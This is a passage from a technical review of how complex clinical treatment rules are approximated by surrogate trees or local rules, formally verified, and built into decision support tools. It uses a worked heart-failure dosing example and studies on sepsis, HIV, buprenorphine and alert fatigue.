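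Decision regions are a natural place for a randomised trial of any surprising recommendation that survives that examination. Doctors already treat similar patients differently there, so random allocation would depart less from normal care than it would elsewhere. Region 2, where pressures are borderline and blood tests are reassuring, looks like a reasonable candidate. For regions 17 and 18, investigators would first need to rule out confounding and the accumulating penalties as explanations for the recommendations, since it would be indefensible for a trial to withhold treatment from the sickest patients because of a badly designed reward.

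## Approximating a complex rule with a simpler one

Decision lists, policy trees and monotone policies limit the form of the rule before the search begins. A developer who already has a complex rule can leave it unchanged and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The 25-leaf tree for hepatitis C was a surrogate because Langevin fitted it to groups that another method had already formed.

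### Fitting a tree to a model's predictions

*Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2025) describes a careful way to build a surrogate from a trial comparing two treatments.

1. Split the patients at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, train a flexible model to predict how much each patient gains from treatment, $\hat\tau(x)=\hat Q(x,1)-\hat Q(x,0)$. Predict each patient's gain with a version of the model that did not train on that patient, so that the tree doesn't copy patterns the model has merely memorised.
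3. Fit a shallow tree that predicts $\hat\tau(x)$ from the patient's characteristics.
4. In the second part, sort the patients with the tree and compare the actual outcomes of treated and untreated patients in each leaf.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it the number in each leaf is only an average of the model's predictions. The held-out patients also provide a measure of the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often the tree and the model recommend the same treatment.

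Huang and colleagues applied the method to 1,056 people with HIV who took zidovudine either alone or with a second drug, zalcitabine. The combination produced an average gain of 13 percentage points in the share of people who avoided AIDS, death or a halving of their CD4 count. The tree split people by weight, earlier treatment and the count of CD8 cells, another type of immune cell. In the held-out half, only people with CD8 counts below 810 who weighed less than 70.9 kg appeared not to benefit. The gain was 22 to 23 points for people with higher CD8 counts and less earlier treatment.

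Fitting a tree directly to the outcomes would have been simpler, but such trees tend to fit noise. In simulations with 500 patients, they often split on irrelevant variables, and in the HIV data their splits changed from one resample to the next. The flexible model smooths out much of this noise before the tree is fitted, but its own errors can carry over to the tree. When Huang and colleagues used a model made of smooth curves, which can't represent a sharp threshold, the trees' cut-offs were in the wrong places.

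An earlier method, model extraction, addresses the shortage of patients that develops as a tree grows, because every split divides the data again. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) noted that the simpler tree doesn't need real outcomes, since the complex model can label any patient, including an invented one. To choose each split, their program generates artificial patients who resemble the real ones and meet the conditions leading to that branch, then runs the complex model on them. This made the trees more stable. With 2,000 artificial patients per split, two trees extracted from the same model shared 52% of their splits on average, compared with 22% for an older method.

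The model in that experiment was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 variables, and the tree revealed a fault in the forest. Among people over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a lower risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these people had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice on preventing diabetes. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential variables, so a list of those variables would not have revealed the problem. The forest also predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a faithful copy of it would predict poorly too.

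Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the results. Some 65% of readers worked out that only the first three lines of a decision list applied to a group of patients, while 91% correctly answered the matching question about a tree. The readers were 46 graduate students trained in machine learning, so busy clinicians might find both forms harder.

### Trees for four heart failure trials

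*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* applies surrogates to a kind of heart failure in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but fills poorly. Most drug trials in this condition have found little average benefit. The investigators reanalysed four trials to see whether some patients benefit while others are harmed. In each trial, they used one regression to remove the part of the outcome that patients' characteristics predict under either treatment, and a second to estimate how each characteristic changes the drug's effect. A patient's predicted benefit is then a weighted sum with dozens of terms.

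To make this usable, the investigators fitted a tree of depth 3 to the predicted benefits in each trial. They kept the measurements in clinical units, so a split reads "blood urea nitrogen at or below 37.5 mg/dL" rather than a number of standard deviations. Each leaf had to hold at least 5% of the patients.

| Trial and drug | Patients | First split | Variation reproduced (R²) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
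| TOPCAT, spironolactone | 1,536 | Diabetes | 0.67 | 79% |
| NEAT-HFpEF, isosorbide mononitrate | 215 | Insulin use | 0.64 | 82% |
| INDIE-HFpEF, inorganic nitrite | 196 | Blood urea nitrogen | 0.59 | 78% |
| RELAX, sildenafil | 191 | Oedema or diabetes | 0.54 | 81% |

The RELAX row has two entries because the paper's text lists oedema first, while the caption to its diagram lists diabetes first. "Agreement" means that the tree and the model both rate a patient's benefit as high, or both as low. If the dividing line is the median, as it is elsewhere in the study, chance agreement would be 50%. The figures appear to come from the patients used to fit the trees, so they are probably too high.

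A cardiologist could apply the spironolactone tree in seconds. It predicts benefit for patients without diabetes, especially those who have bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical wiring) and take no statin. It predicts harm for patients with diabetes, especially those who take glucose-lowering tablets and have a creatinine clearance of 71.9 mL/min or less, a sign of reduced kidney function.

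The tree is misleading about how the model treats kidney function, though. The model's largest reported weight raises the predicted benefit of spironolactone when creatinine clearance is below 30. This doesn't strictly contradict the tree, which puts mild and severe kidney disease in the same leaf, and other kidney measures in the model have the opposite effect. But a reader of the tree would conclude that poor kidney function predicts harm, and would not see the weight that most needs questioning. Doctors usually avoid spironolactone in severe kidney disease because it can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

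The models are also uncertain. In TOPCAT, spironolactone improved quality of life by 2.4 points on a 100-point questionnaire among patients with high predicted benefit and worsened it by 4.8 points among the rest. Three of the four models separated patients significantly in their own trial, but only one did so in any other trial. The investigators take this as evidence that each model captured something specific to its drug, though they acknowledge in their methods section that overfitting would produce much the same pattern. Comparing actual outcomes within each leaf would help, but a leaf in the RELAX tree may hold only ten patients, about five on each treatment.

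### When high agreement hides a large loss

Suppose that 1,000 patients each need one of two treatments. For 950 of them, the better treatment is better by only 0.1 points. For the other 50, it is better by 10 points. Choosing correctly for everyone gains $950\times0.1+50\times10=595$ points over choosing wrongly for everyone. Two surrogates imitate a rule that always chooses correctly:

| Surrogate's mistakes | Agreement with the rule | Points lost | Share of available benefit lost |
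|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 patients with large gaps | 95% | 500 | 84% |
| 300 of the patients with small gaps | 70% | 30 | 5% |

The surrogate with the higher fidelity is far worse for patients. A shallow tree can easily make this kind of mistake because the 50 patients who matter are only 5% of the sample, which just meets the heart failure study's minimum leaf size.

A better measure follows from the definition of value. Let $d$ be the original rule and $g$ the surrogate. Using the surrogate costs a patient with characteristics $x$

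$$Q(x,d(x))-Q(x,g(x)).$$

This is zero whenever the two agree. When they disagree about two treatments, $d$ has chosen the better one according to $Q$, so the cost is the whole gap between them, $\Delta(x)=|Q(x,1)-Q(x,0)|$. Averaging over patients gives

$$V(d)-V(g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{g(X_i)\ne d(X_i)\}\,\Delta(X_i).$$

The first surrogate loses 0.5 points per patient and the second loses 0.03. With every gap set to 1, the formula becomes the disagreement rate, so fidelity is a fair measure only if every mistake loses the same number of points.

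R² doesn't measure whether the tree and the model recommend the same treatment. If the model predicts a benefit of 6 points and the tree predicts 12, the error is 6 points, but both recommend treatment, so the patient loses nothing by following the tree. If the model predicts 4 points of harm and the tree predicts 1 point of benefit, the error is only 5 points, but the tree recommends a treatment that the model predicts would harm the patient.

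Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove the matching result for repeated decisions. The total value lost is the sum of the gaps in value between the surrogate's actions and the original policy's, taken over the states the surrogate reaches. In one of their examples, a policy that departs from the original at only a small share of steps loses the entire reward, and another that departs at a large share loses almost nothing. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore trains the tree mainly on states where the worst action would lose the most value. It lets the tree act, labels the states it reaches with the original policy's choices, and retrains. Letting the tree act works in a computer game, but hospital records contain only the states that followed doctors' own choices, so training a surrogate for sepsis treatment this way would need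 a simulator. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, which is an argument for optimising a tree directly for value, as policy trees do.

The gaps in the formula are the complex model's estimates, so any errors in the model affect them too. If the model overestimates a drug's benefit, a surrogate that recommends a different drug may be right, but the formula will count that choice as a loss. Analysts should therefore also estimate the surrogate's value from held-out outcomes.

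In *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, Acharva and Yener (2026) compare surrogate policies with the originals on both value and recommendations. In one example, each policy selects up to 70% of obese people for help to prevent diabetes. Across three such problems, the estimated share of people who avoided the bad outcome differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between each surrogate and its original. But the overlap in who was selected (the number chosen by both policies divided by the number chosen by either) ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. If both policies fill all their places, an overlap of 0.74 means that the surrogate leaves out 15% of the people the original selects.

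Either near-ties or noisy data could explain why different selections produce such similar results. None of the planned comparisons between policies was statistically significant, even those involving crude patient clusters, so the data may have been too limited to tell good selections from bad ones. Similar results are therefore a weak reason for people who lose their place to accept the change.

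### A separate rule for every patient

One shallow tree has to describe the complex rule for everyone. Local approximation gives each patient a separate simple rule that only has to be accurate for similar people. Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026), in *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, propose a method called LI-ITR:

1. Train a neural network to predict the outcome from the patient's characteristics and treatment.
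2. Generate many slightly altered copies of the patient. A second network compresses the measurements into a few largely independent numbers, shifts those numbers a little and converts them back, so that related measurements change together.
3. Assign each copy a treatment at random and record the first network's prediction.
4. Fit several linear models to the copies, along with a third network that decides which model covers which copies. The model that covers the real patient becomes that patient's rule.

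LIME, an older and widely used method, fits a single linear model and changes each measurement separately, which can create implausible patients. In simulations, LI-ITR chose the better treatment for more than 99% of patients and LIME for about 88%. LI-ITR was designed for situations like the simulated one, where the benefit was linear within each of four regions, but it still chose the better treatment for more than 98% of patients when the team added a curved term.

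The team then applied LI-ITR to 1,819 women starting hormone treatment for breast cancer with either tamoxifen or an aromatase inhibitor. The outcome was the change after 4 to 12 weeks in AST, an enzyme that rises in the blood when liver cells are damaged. The neural network explained 91% of the variation in this change among test patients. But the change is the later level minus the starting level, and the starting level was one of the network's inputs. Based on the reported spread of AST levels, predicting the average later level for every patient would already explain about 60% of the variation. The network's accuracy in predicting the change is therefore weak evidence that it can identify which drug suits which patient.

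LI-ITR recommended tamoxifen for 94% of the 454 test patients, although doctors had given it to only a quarter of the women. The estimated average fall in AST was 2.92 units under the local rules, 2.80 under the network they imitate and 2.73 with tamoxifen for everyone. The local rules have no obvious way to beat the network they imitate, so that difference is probably chance. On this outcome, giving everyone tamoxifen does about as well as using 454 separate rules. The 0.19-unit difference between them depends on just 28 women for whom the local rules prefer an aromatase inhibitor, and a rough calculation from the spread of AST changes gives it a standard error of at least 0.4 units.

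Doctors still shouldn't follow that advice on this evidence, because AST at 12 weeks doesn't show whether the cancer will return. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025), which uses "surrogate" to mean a stand-in outcome, not a stand-in model, points out that the best rule for the stand-in may not improve the real outcome and may even worsen it. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues argue that the two treatments offer many patients similar long-term survival. But their rules would move most women from one drug to the other, so even a small difference in recurrence could matter more than a difference of a few units in a liver enzyme.

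A local rule shows which measurements a recommendation depends on, which can help a doctor check it against the patient, but it doesn't show the whole policy. A guideline committee can read a tree once, argue about a doubtful branch and remove it. With LI-ITR, it would face a new rule for every patient, and the rules can conflict. When the team compared two women, higher creatinine counted towards tamoxifen for one and against it for the other. Race and marital status had larger weights in the second woman's rule. If a tree split on marital status, every reviewer would see it and could demand a reason, whereas only the doctor treating that patient sees the weight in a local rule.

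Doctors also can't learn such a policy through practice, because what they learn from one patient may not hold for the next. Bastani, Kim and Bastani make the related objection that someone has to validate each local explanation separately. Their physician noticed that unrelated diagnoses lowered the predicted risk for a whole group, a pattern that might have looked like a harmless oddity in a single patient.

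### Proving properties of an unreadable rule

Researchers disagree about whether a treatment rule must be readable, as the next section describes. Reviewers can use formal checking to examine a rule without simplifying it. A reviewer states a property that the rule should have, and a program calculates whether the property holds, or how likely it is to hold, in a model of the patients.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied this to a neural network that chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor. The patient model was a public benchmark built from about 17,000 sepsis patients with the AI Clinician's method, and it has 716 clusters as states and the same 25 actions. COOL-MC, the checking software, runs the policy in each state and keeps only the transitions that follow the treatment it chooses. With no choices left, the probability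 of survival from state $s$ satisfies

$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}T\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,p(s'),$$

with $p=1$ for survival and $p=0$ for death. Solving these equations gives an exact answer for the model, with no need to simulate patients.

The software also labels states in clinical terms, such as "high SOFA" for those in the top quarter of an organ-failure score. Users can then ask, for example, how likely a patient is to survive without ever entering a high-SOFA state. No policy can raise that probability above 47% in this model. Overall survival ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best, and the trained network achieves the maximum. About 22% of patients survive without ever receiving either treatment, and 54% at some point receive the highest fluid dose with no vasopressor.

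Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival the most, and this was the most influential input in 93% of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition. The network may also be using the previous dose to recognise the cluster, since its inputs come from only 716 sets of cluster averages. Either behaviour could fail with real patients, whose measurements don't match those averages.

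The survival figures are exact for the model, but the model's transition probabilities are estimated from records made between 2001 and 2012, with the confounding and rarely tried treatments that affect any policy learned from such data. The checked policy has a death rate of 12.5%, compared with 22.5% in the AI Clinician's data, which came from the same hospital. Taken literally, this would mean that different doses of fluid and vasopressor could prevent over 40% of deaths. The policy much more likely exploits errors in the estimated probabilities. Analysts could vary those probabilities within their margins of error and report the worst result, although this would not correct for confounding.

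A proof about the recommendations themselves is more secure, because it doesn't depend on what happens to patients afterwards. For example, it might show that the policy never withholds vasopressors in a state with low blood pressure. A reviewer could use such a check to look for minimal treatment of the sickest patients without reading 716 rows. But the labels describe cluster averages, so the proof would not cover a patient with low blood pressure in a cluster whose average is normal.

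A program can close this gap by checking every possible combination of measurements that leads to each leaf of a tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted their trees for this purpose, and their checker found a starting position from which one tree would lose a simple video game. But a proof about the tree does not apply to the network it imitates, so a hospital that wanted the guarantee would have to use the tree rather than the network to choose treatments.

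## Turning a rule into steps inside a decision support tool

A hospital with a complex treatment rule can replace it with a shorter one or have software run it unchanged. Researchers have argued over this choice for years, mostly for predictive models, but their arguments also apply to treatment rules.

### Readable rules or tested tools

Cynthia Rudin (2019) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation added to a complex model can't match the model for every person, because if it did, it could replace the model. It will therefore mislead some users, who can't tell when this happens. Rudin also doubts that readable models are usually much less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, many models often predict about equally well, and at least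 one of them is likely to be simple. In her main example, from criminal justice, three if-then statements about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. A typing error is easy to miss among 130 inputs, but anyone using the three statements would probably notice a wrong age.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, however, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that hospitals should ask for careful evidence that a tool works for a stated purpose, and should not reject an accurate tool because nobody can explain it. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. Medicine has also adopted treatments that made biological sense but turned out to be useless or harmful. McCoy,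 Brenna and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Believing in Black Boxes* that machine learning can meet the standards of evidence-based medicine without being explainable.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, cites an American study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia in which a decision support tool was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. The review contrasts tools built into clinicians' work, like this one, with tools that only display alerts. The benefit may therefore come as much from how the tool fitted into care as from its model, which is a reason to test the whole tool and not just the rule inside it.

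London's comparison with drugs is limited because a rule's inputs can change when a laboratory switches units or a new record system stores weight differently, whereas an aspirin tablet has the same contents in every hospital. A good trial supports using the tested version of a tool in similar patients with similar data. Under those conditions, insisting on a readable rule could deprive patients of a proven benefit. Few learned treatment rules have that kind of evidence. Rudin's position is much stronger when the only evidence is off-policy evaluation, under which even a policy of never treating sepsis has scored well, because reading the rule is then one of the few ways to find its mistakes.

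Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between a complex model and a simple tool by running the model in advance and printing its answers. Belthangady, Giampanis and colleagues (2022) did this for type 2 diabetes in *Causal deep learning reveals the comparative effectiveness of antihyperglycemic treatments*. They used a neural network to help compare 81 drug combinations in 141,625 snapshots of patients' insurance records, then ranked the combinations separately for ten groups of patients. A doctor can find the right list from the patient's age, insulin use and number of other chronic illnesses. Patients on one of the three top-ranked treatments had an average extra fall of 0.69 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. That average is probably too high, because it covers only the groups with a statistically significant difference. Many treatments ranked next to each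 other may also work about equally well, and the lists give drug classes but not doses.

Even with a printed list, the doctor has to find the facts, check for reasons not to use the drug and write the order. Software can help with all three tasks, whether or not the rule is readable.

### A dosing rule and a patient

Suppose the software has to apply a learned rule that sets the daily dose of a heart failure drug. The drug comes in 25 mg tablets and can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Clinicians measure kidney function by eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood.

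| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Target dose | 1.2 mg per kg of body weight if eGFR is 60 or more, 0.9 mg per kg if it is at least 30 but below 60; round down to whole tablets |
| Patients not covered | Under 18, pregnant, on dialysis, or eGFR below 30 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | Up to 5.0: move towards the target dose. Above 5.0 and up to 5.5: do not increase. Above 5.5: stop the drug and assess urgently |
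| Limits | Change by at most one tablet per visit; never exceed 100 mg a day |
| Next check | Potassium after one week, visit after two |

The patient is a 68-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has taken one tablet a day for two weeks. Her eGFR this morning was 52. The laboratory couldn't report her potassium because red blood cells had burst in the tube, which makes the reading falsely high. Her last result, 4.6, is 16 days old.

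### When the tool runs

Some tools run on a schedule. *Creation of an algorithm for clinical decision support* (dela Cruz, Walker and colleagues, 2021) sets out a treatment plan for primary care doctors who prescribe buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction, in which the software reassesses patients every two weeks. Other tools run before an appointment. A cancer programme described in *A mixed methods evaluation of patient perspectives* sends patients a symptom questionnaire 72 hours before they see an oncologist, but no more than once every 30 days. Severe scores trigger a message to the clinician. In the heart failure example, the tool runs when the doctor opens the patient's record at the two-week visit.

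Two technical standards help developers avoid building these connections from scratch for every hospital. One, Arden Syntax, is a language for writing medical rules as separate modules. Each module specifies which event starts it, what data it reads, how it reaches a conclusion and what it then does. Hospitals can share the logic, but each usually has to rewrite the instructions for finding data, such as a potassium result, in its own database.

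CDS Hooks is a newer standard that lets a record system call outside software at set moments, such as when a doctor opens a chart or is about to sign an order. The record system can send the patient's data in a common format called FHIR. The software returns a "card" with information, a suggested order or a link to an app. This setup suits complex rules because the model can stay on a server, so the hospital doesn't have to rebuild it. Neither standard guarantees that the rule is right or that the patient's recorded weight is recent.

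### Missing and outdated values

Developers must first decide which facts the tool can rely on. *Using Data-driven Clinical Decision Support to Integrate Precision Cancer Symptom Management* (Cooley, Lenert and colleagues, 2025) discusses this choice for cancer symptoms. *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology*, a review that draws lessons from Cooley's work with two record systems, recommends building the logic around data that the record reliably contains. A clinician should confirm any decision that rests on doubtful data or could cause harm if wrong.

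Some criteria are too vague for software to use. Dennstädt, Treffers and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*, which develops an algorithm for choosing a radiation dose when cancer has spread to bone. They began with three criteria: whether the tumour was "complicated", how much cancer there was and how long the patient was likely to live. They replaced "complicated" with whether there was a fracture or pressure on the spinal nerves, and the amount of cancer with the number of bone tumours. For life expectancy, they used the type of cancer, a score for daily functioning and whether the cancer had reached the brain or other organs.

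A value can still be missing for a particular patient. Filling in an average is risky when choosing a dose, though it is convenient when training a model. It is safer to run the rule with every plausible value and see whether the recommendation changes. If the heart failure patient's weight were missing but she plainly weighed between 60 and 80 kg, the tool could continue, because every weight in that range leads to 50 mg. Her missing potassium can't be handled this way, since different values would mean raising the dose, keeping it or stopping the drug. The tool should therefore request a new blood test and leave the dose unchanged until the result arrives.

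In *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, Allenbrand (2026) states the general principle that a test has value for a decision only if at least one possible result would change the action. Developers can use this principle to decide which missing values should stop the tool and which it can ignore.

The woman's potassium was measured 16 days ago, two days before she started the drug, so the result can't show how the drug has affected her. Many tools would still accept it if their age limit were, for instance, 30 days. The tool should check both how old a measurement is and whether it came after the last change of dose.

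### Patients the rule doesn't cover

Treatment rules don't cover every patient. The radiation algorithm doesn't account for earlier radiotherapy to the same area, although this may require a different dose. The buprenorphine algorithm doesn't cover the first days of treatment or assess chronic pain. Unless developers program the software to exclude these cases, it will still produce a recommendation that looks like any other.

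*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reports that Oncoguide, a guideline-based cancer tool, agreed with specialist teams on 81% of 109 patients with colorectal cancer. In 92% of the disagreements, no guideline recommendation existed. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* similarly finds that agreement between AI systems and specialists is high where guidelines are clear and lower for frail patients and rare tumours. Agreement doesn't prove that either side is right, but it is sensible to withhold a tool's advice for frail patients, patients with rare tumours and those without a guideline recommendation until someone has tested it in these groups.

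An example in Allenbrand's paper shows how easily an exclusion can be overlooked. A 71-year-old has suspected pneumonia, a fever of 39.1 °C, failing organs and a mean arterial pressure of 63 mmHg. The example assumes a 30% chance of bacterial sepsis that needs immediate antibiotics, and at that risk the model recommends observation if no further test is available. But sepsis guidelines recommend immediate antibiotics when shock is possible, as it is at this blood pressure. Allenbrand also says that testing should not delay treatment when sepsis or shock is sufficiently likely. The numbers are only illustrative, but a real tool built on them would have to exclude this patient.

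The woman with heart failure meets none of the exclusions in the dosing rule, so the tool can continue.

### Looking up the answer

Allenbrand proposes solving the model in advance for a grid of risks, test results, time intervals and judgements about outcomes. At the bedside, the tool then only has to find the matching entry or make a small calculation.

The sepsis example shows how such a table comes about. Correct treatment and correct observation each score 100, unnecessary antibiotics score 45, and a missed case scores 0. If $p$ is the probability of sepsis, treatment is the better choice when

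$$100p+45(1-p)\ge 100(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when } p\ge\tfrac{55}{155}\approx0.355.$$

A blood test for procalcitonin, which tends to rise in bacterial infections, would raise a 30% risk to 61% if positive and lower it to 11% if negative. The results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the test can change the decision. Its cost and delay count as 3 points. Repeating the calculation for other starting risks gives a table with three rows:

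| Estimated risk of sepsis | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Below 16% | Observe without the test |
| 16% to 61% | Test, then treat if positive and observe if negative |
| Above 61% | Treat without the test |

In this small case, the lookup table is itself a readable rule. Larger models need far bigger tables or approximate solutions. The table also doesn't show some of the value judgements behind it. If a missed case scored 40 instead of 0, the treatment threshold would rise from 35.5% to 47.8%. A positive result for lactate, another blood test, would raise the 30% risk to 44.7%, so the patient would get antibiotics under the original scores but observation under the changed ones. A modest error in the starting risk can also change the decision. If the starting risk were 20%, a positive lactate would raise it only to 32%, below both thresholds. Allenbrand therefore recommends warning clinicians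 when nearby estimates lead to different actions.

The heart failure patient's new potassium result arrives after two hours and is 4.8. Her eGFR of 52 gives a target of 0.9 mg per kg, or 63 mg, which rounds down to two tablets. The tool then checks this dose against the limits, and the dose passes because it is one tablet more than she takes now and below 100 mg.

### Limits on what the rule may recommend

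Hard limits protect patients when the rule or its data are wrong. The buprenorphine algorithm, for example, never recommends more than 24 mg a day, because higher doses have shown no added benefit.

A rule that learns during use needs more safeguards than a fixed one. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025) describe such a system in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*. Before the system acts, a separate set of fixed rules checks vital signs, dose limits, conflicting drugs and data quality. If a check fails, the system switches to a conservative treatment, and if blood oxygen is very low, it also requests an expert's opinion. Keeping the fixed rules separate is sensible because developers can review them even though the learned policy keeps changing.

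A cautious default that gives little treatment can be the most dangerous choice for a very sick patient. Qin and colleagues measure safety as the share of recommendations that pass the system's own checks, and all their patients are simulated, so a high score would not show that the checks are the right ones.

The system also asks for expert input when it is uncertain, but its measure of uncertainty can be misleading. Five networks estimate the value of each treatment, and the system divides the standard deviation of their estimates by the mean. It therefore asks for input when the estimates average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, but not when they average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, even though the second standard deviation is 200 times as large. Comparing the standard deviation with the gap between the estimated values of the two best treatments would better show whether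 the choice is in doubt.

### An order the doctor can sign, change or refuse

The heart failure tool can now display a specific recommendation: "Increase to 50 mg once daily. Check potassium in 7 days. Review in 14 days." The doctor should be able to sign the prescription and the blood test order together. The next section covers what else belongs on the screen, such as reasons and alternatives.

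The buprenorphine algorithm is less definite. It first checks whether the patient has taken the drug as prescribed, which means missing no more than one day in the past week and not taking extra. If not, it advises the doctor to deal with the cause before changing anything else. Otherwise, it classifies the patient's response by the fall in a symptom score and by any recent use of other opioids. The response and the week of treatment determine the advice:

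| Week | Full response | Partial response | Minimal or no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Continue dose | Continue or increase dose | Increase dose |
| 6 | Continue dose | Counsel, and either increase dose or split it into two a day | Same two choices, or refer to a specialist |
| 10 | Continue dose | Increase dose, counsel or refer | Refer |

Several cells leave the doctor a choice. This is reasonable where evidence is limited, and dela Cruz and colleagues describe a patient whose doctor rightly keeps the dose unchanged because the patient's life is improving. But the tool is for doctors who don't specialise in addiction, and they may want more help with these choices. The software also omits an exception that trainers teach, which is to consider a higher dose when patients take the drug irregularly because of cravings or withdrawal. A doctor who missed the training would see only the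 advice to deal with the irregular use first.

The tool should make it easy for clinicians to refuse a recommendation and should briefly ask them why. Dennstädt and colleagues suggest using the reasons clinicians document to improve the algorithm. When specialist teams departed from Oncoguide's advice on breast cancer, their recorded reasons were unusual features of the tumour (three cases), other illnesses (two) and entry into a clinical trial (one). A short menu could cover most of these reasons. If doctors keep choosing the same one, the rule probably lacks an input or an exclusion. The tool can send the reasons back to the developers through CDS Hooks. Yet *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that none of the 11 studies it reviewed reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it.

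Every recommendation also needs an expiry time. The advice to take 50 mg depends on a potassium of 4.8, so a doctor who returns to the screen three days later should get a fresh calculation. The buprenorphine algorithm also uses longer intervals. It moves patients to visits every four weeks once a full response has lasted at least four weeks, and it stops recommending more primary care treatment after 12 weeks with little response.

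### Protocols that clinicians followed

Critical care has long used software that gives instructions one at a time. Alan Morris and colleagues in Salt Lake City developed computerised protocols for patients on ventilators. The protocols were detailed enough that different clinicians with the same patient data would get the same instruction, such as a specific change in oxygen or pressure. Clinicians could decline any instruction.

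In *Efficacy of Computerized Decision Support for Mechanical Ventilation*, East, Heermann, Morris and colleagues (1999) tested the protocols in 200 patients with severe lung failure at ten American centres. The software produced 38,546 instructions, and clinicians followed 94% of them. Patients treated with the protocols had less organ dysfunction and less lung injury from overstretching, but survival did not differ significantly.

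The trial shows that clinicians will follow very detailed computer advice around the clock. It's less clear that they would follow a learned rule as readily, because experts had written these protocols and refined them over years at the bedside. A high acceptance rate can also be a sign that clinicians have stopped checking the advice.

### Faults that arise in translation

Turning a document into software exposes ambiguities that a reader might never notice. In the buprenorphine algorithm, a fall of 25–75% in the symptom score counts as a partial response, but the same fall with opioid use in the past two weeks counts as a minimal response. A patient whose score has fallen from 8 to 4 and who used heroin once last week meets both definitions. At week 10, a partial response would let the doctor raise the dose, while a minimal response would leave referral as the only option. The treatment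 therefore depends on which definition the programmer has the software check first.

The meaning of an input can also change during treatment. One question on the symptom checklist is about how strongly the patient feels the effects of opioids. Buprenorphine blocks those effects, so an answer that points to addiction before treatment may later show that the drug is working. Dela Cruz and colleagues recognise this and say trials should examine whether to reverse the scoring. They had not tested the algorithm in practice when they published it.

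The radiation algorithm has a different problem, a conflict with one of its sources. Dutch guidelines recommend a single treatment of 8 gray (the unit of radiation dose) for patients likely to live less than a year. The algorithm uses a cut-off of six months for patients with a complicated tumour and more than three bone tumours. One of these patients who is expected to live nine months would therefore get one treatment under the guideline and ten treatments of 3 gray under the algorithm. The shorter cut-off may be defensible, since single treatments have to be repeated more often (20% of the time, compared with 8%). But a doctor who knows the guideline will wonder whether the difference is deliberate, so the tool should include an explanation.

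Rounding can also change a recommendation. If the heart failure tool rounded to the nearest tablet instead of rounding down, the 63 mg target would become 75 mg instead of the intended 50 mg. If it rounded eGFR before checking the exclusions, a patient at 29.6 would count as 30 and get a drug that the rule doesn't allow. Rounding matters less when the options are nearly tied. In the sepsis example, rounding the threshold from 35.5% to 40% would deny antibiotics to a patient at 37%, but by the model's own scores the loss would be only about 2 points out of 100.

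Errors in units are often larger and can be harder to see. Suppose someone enters the heart failure patient's weight as 154, in pounds, and the tool reads it as kilograms. The tool calculates a target of 139 mg, which the limits reduce to 100 mg overall and 50 mg for today. Today's recommendation is correct only by luck, and over the next two visits the dose would rise to 100 mg, twice what the rule intends. Because the limits hide the error as well as slow its effect, a tool should tell the clinician whenever a limit has determined the dose. It should also ask the clinician to confirm any weight that differs sharply from the last one.

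Developers can catch some of these faults before anyone uses the tool. *Increasing Complexity in Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* describes a tool for managing lung cancer symptoms, for which the team listed and tested every possible path through each algorithm. This is a good way to find dead ends and coding mistakes, but it can't show that the specification is right or that the record supplies weight in the expected units. To check those, developers need to run the tool on real records and have a clinician compare the results with the patients' charts.

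### Too many alerts

A correct recommendation doesn't help if the doctor closes it unread. In their review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors who see many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss the important ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue.

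Override rates are hard to interpret by themselves. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined hospital alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Clinicians overrode 73% of the alerts, and 60% of those overrides were appropriate. An appropriate override suggests a problem with the alert rather than with the clinician's decision, so developers need to review a sample of overrides to learn how many were appropriate.

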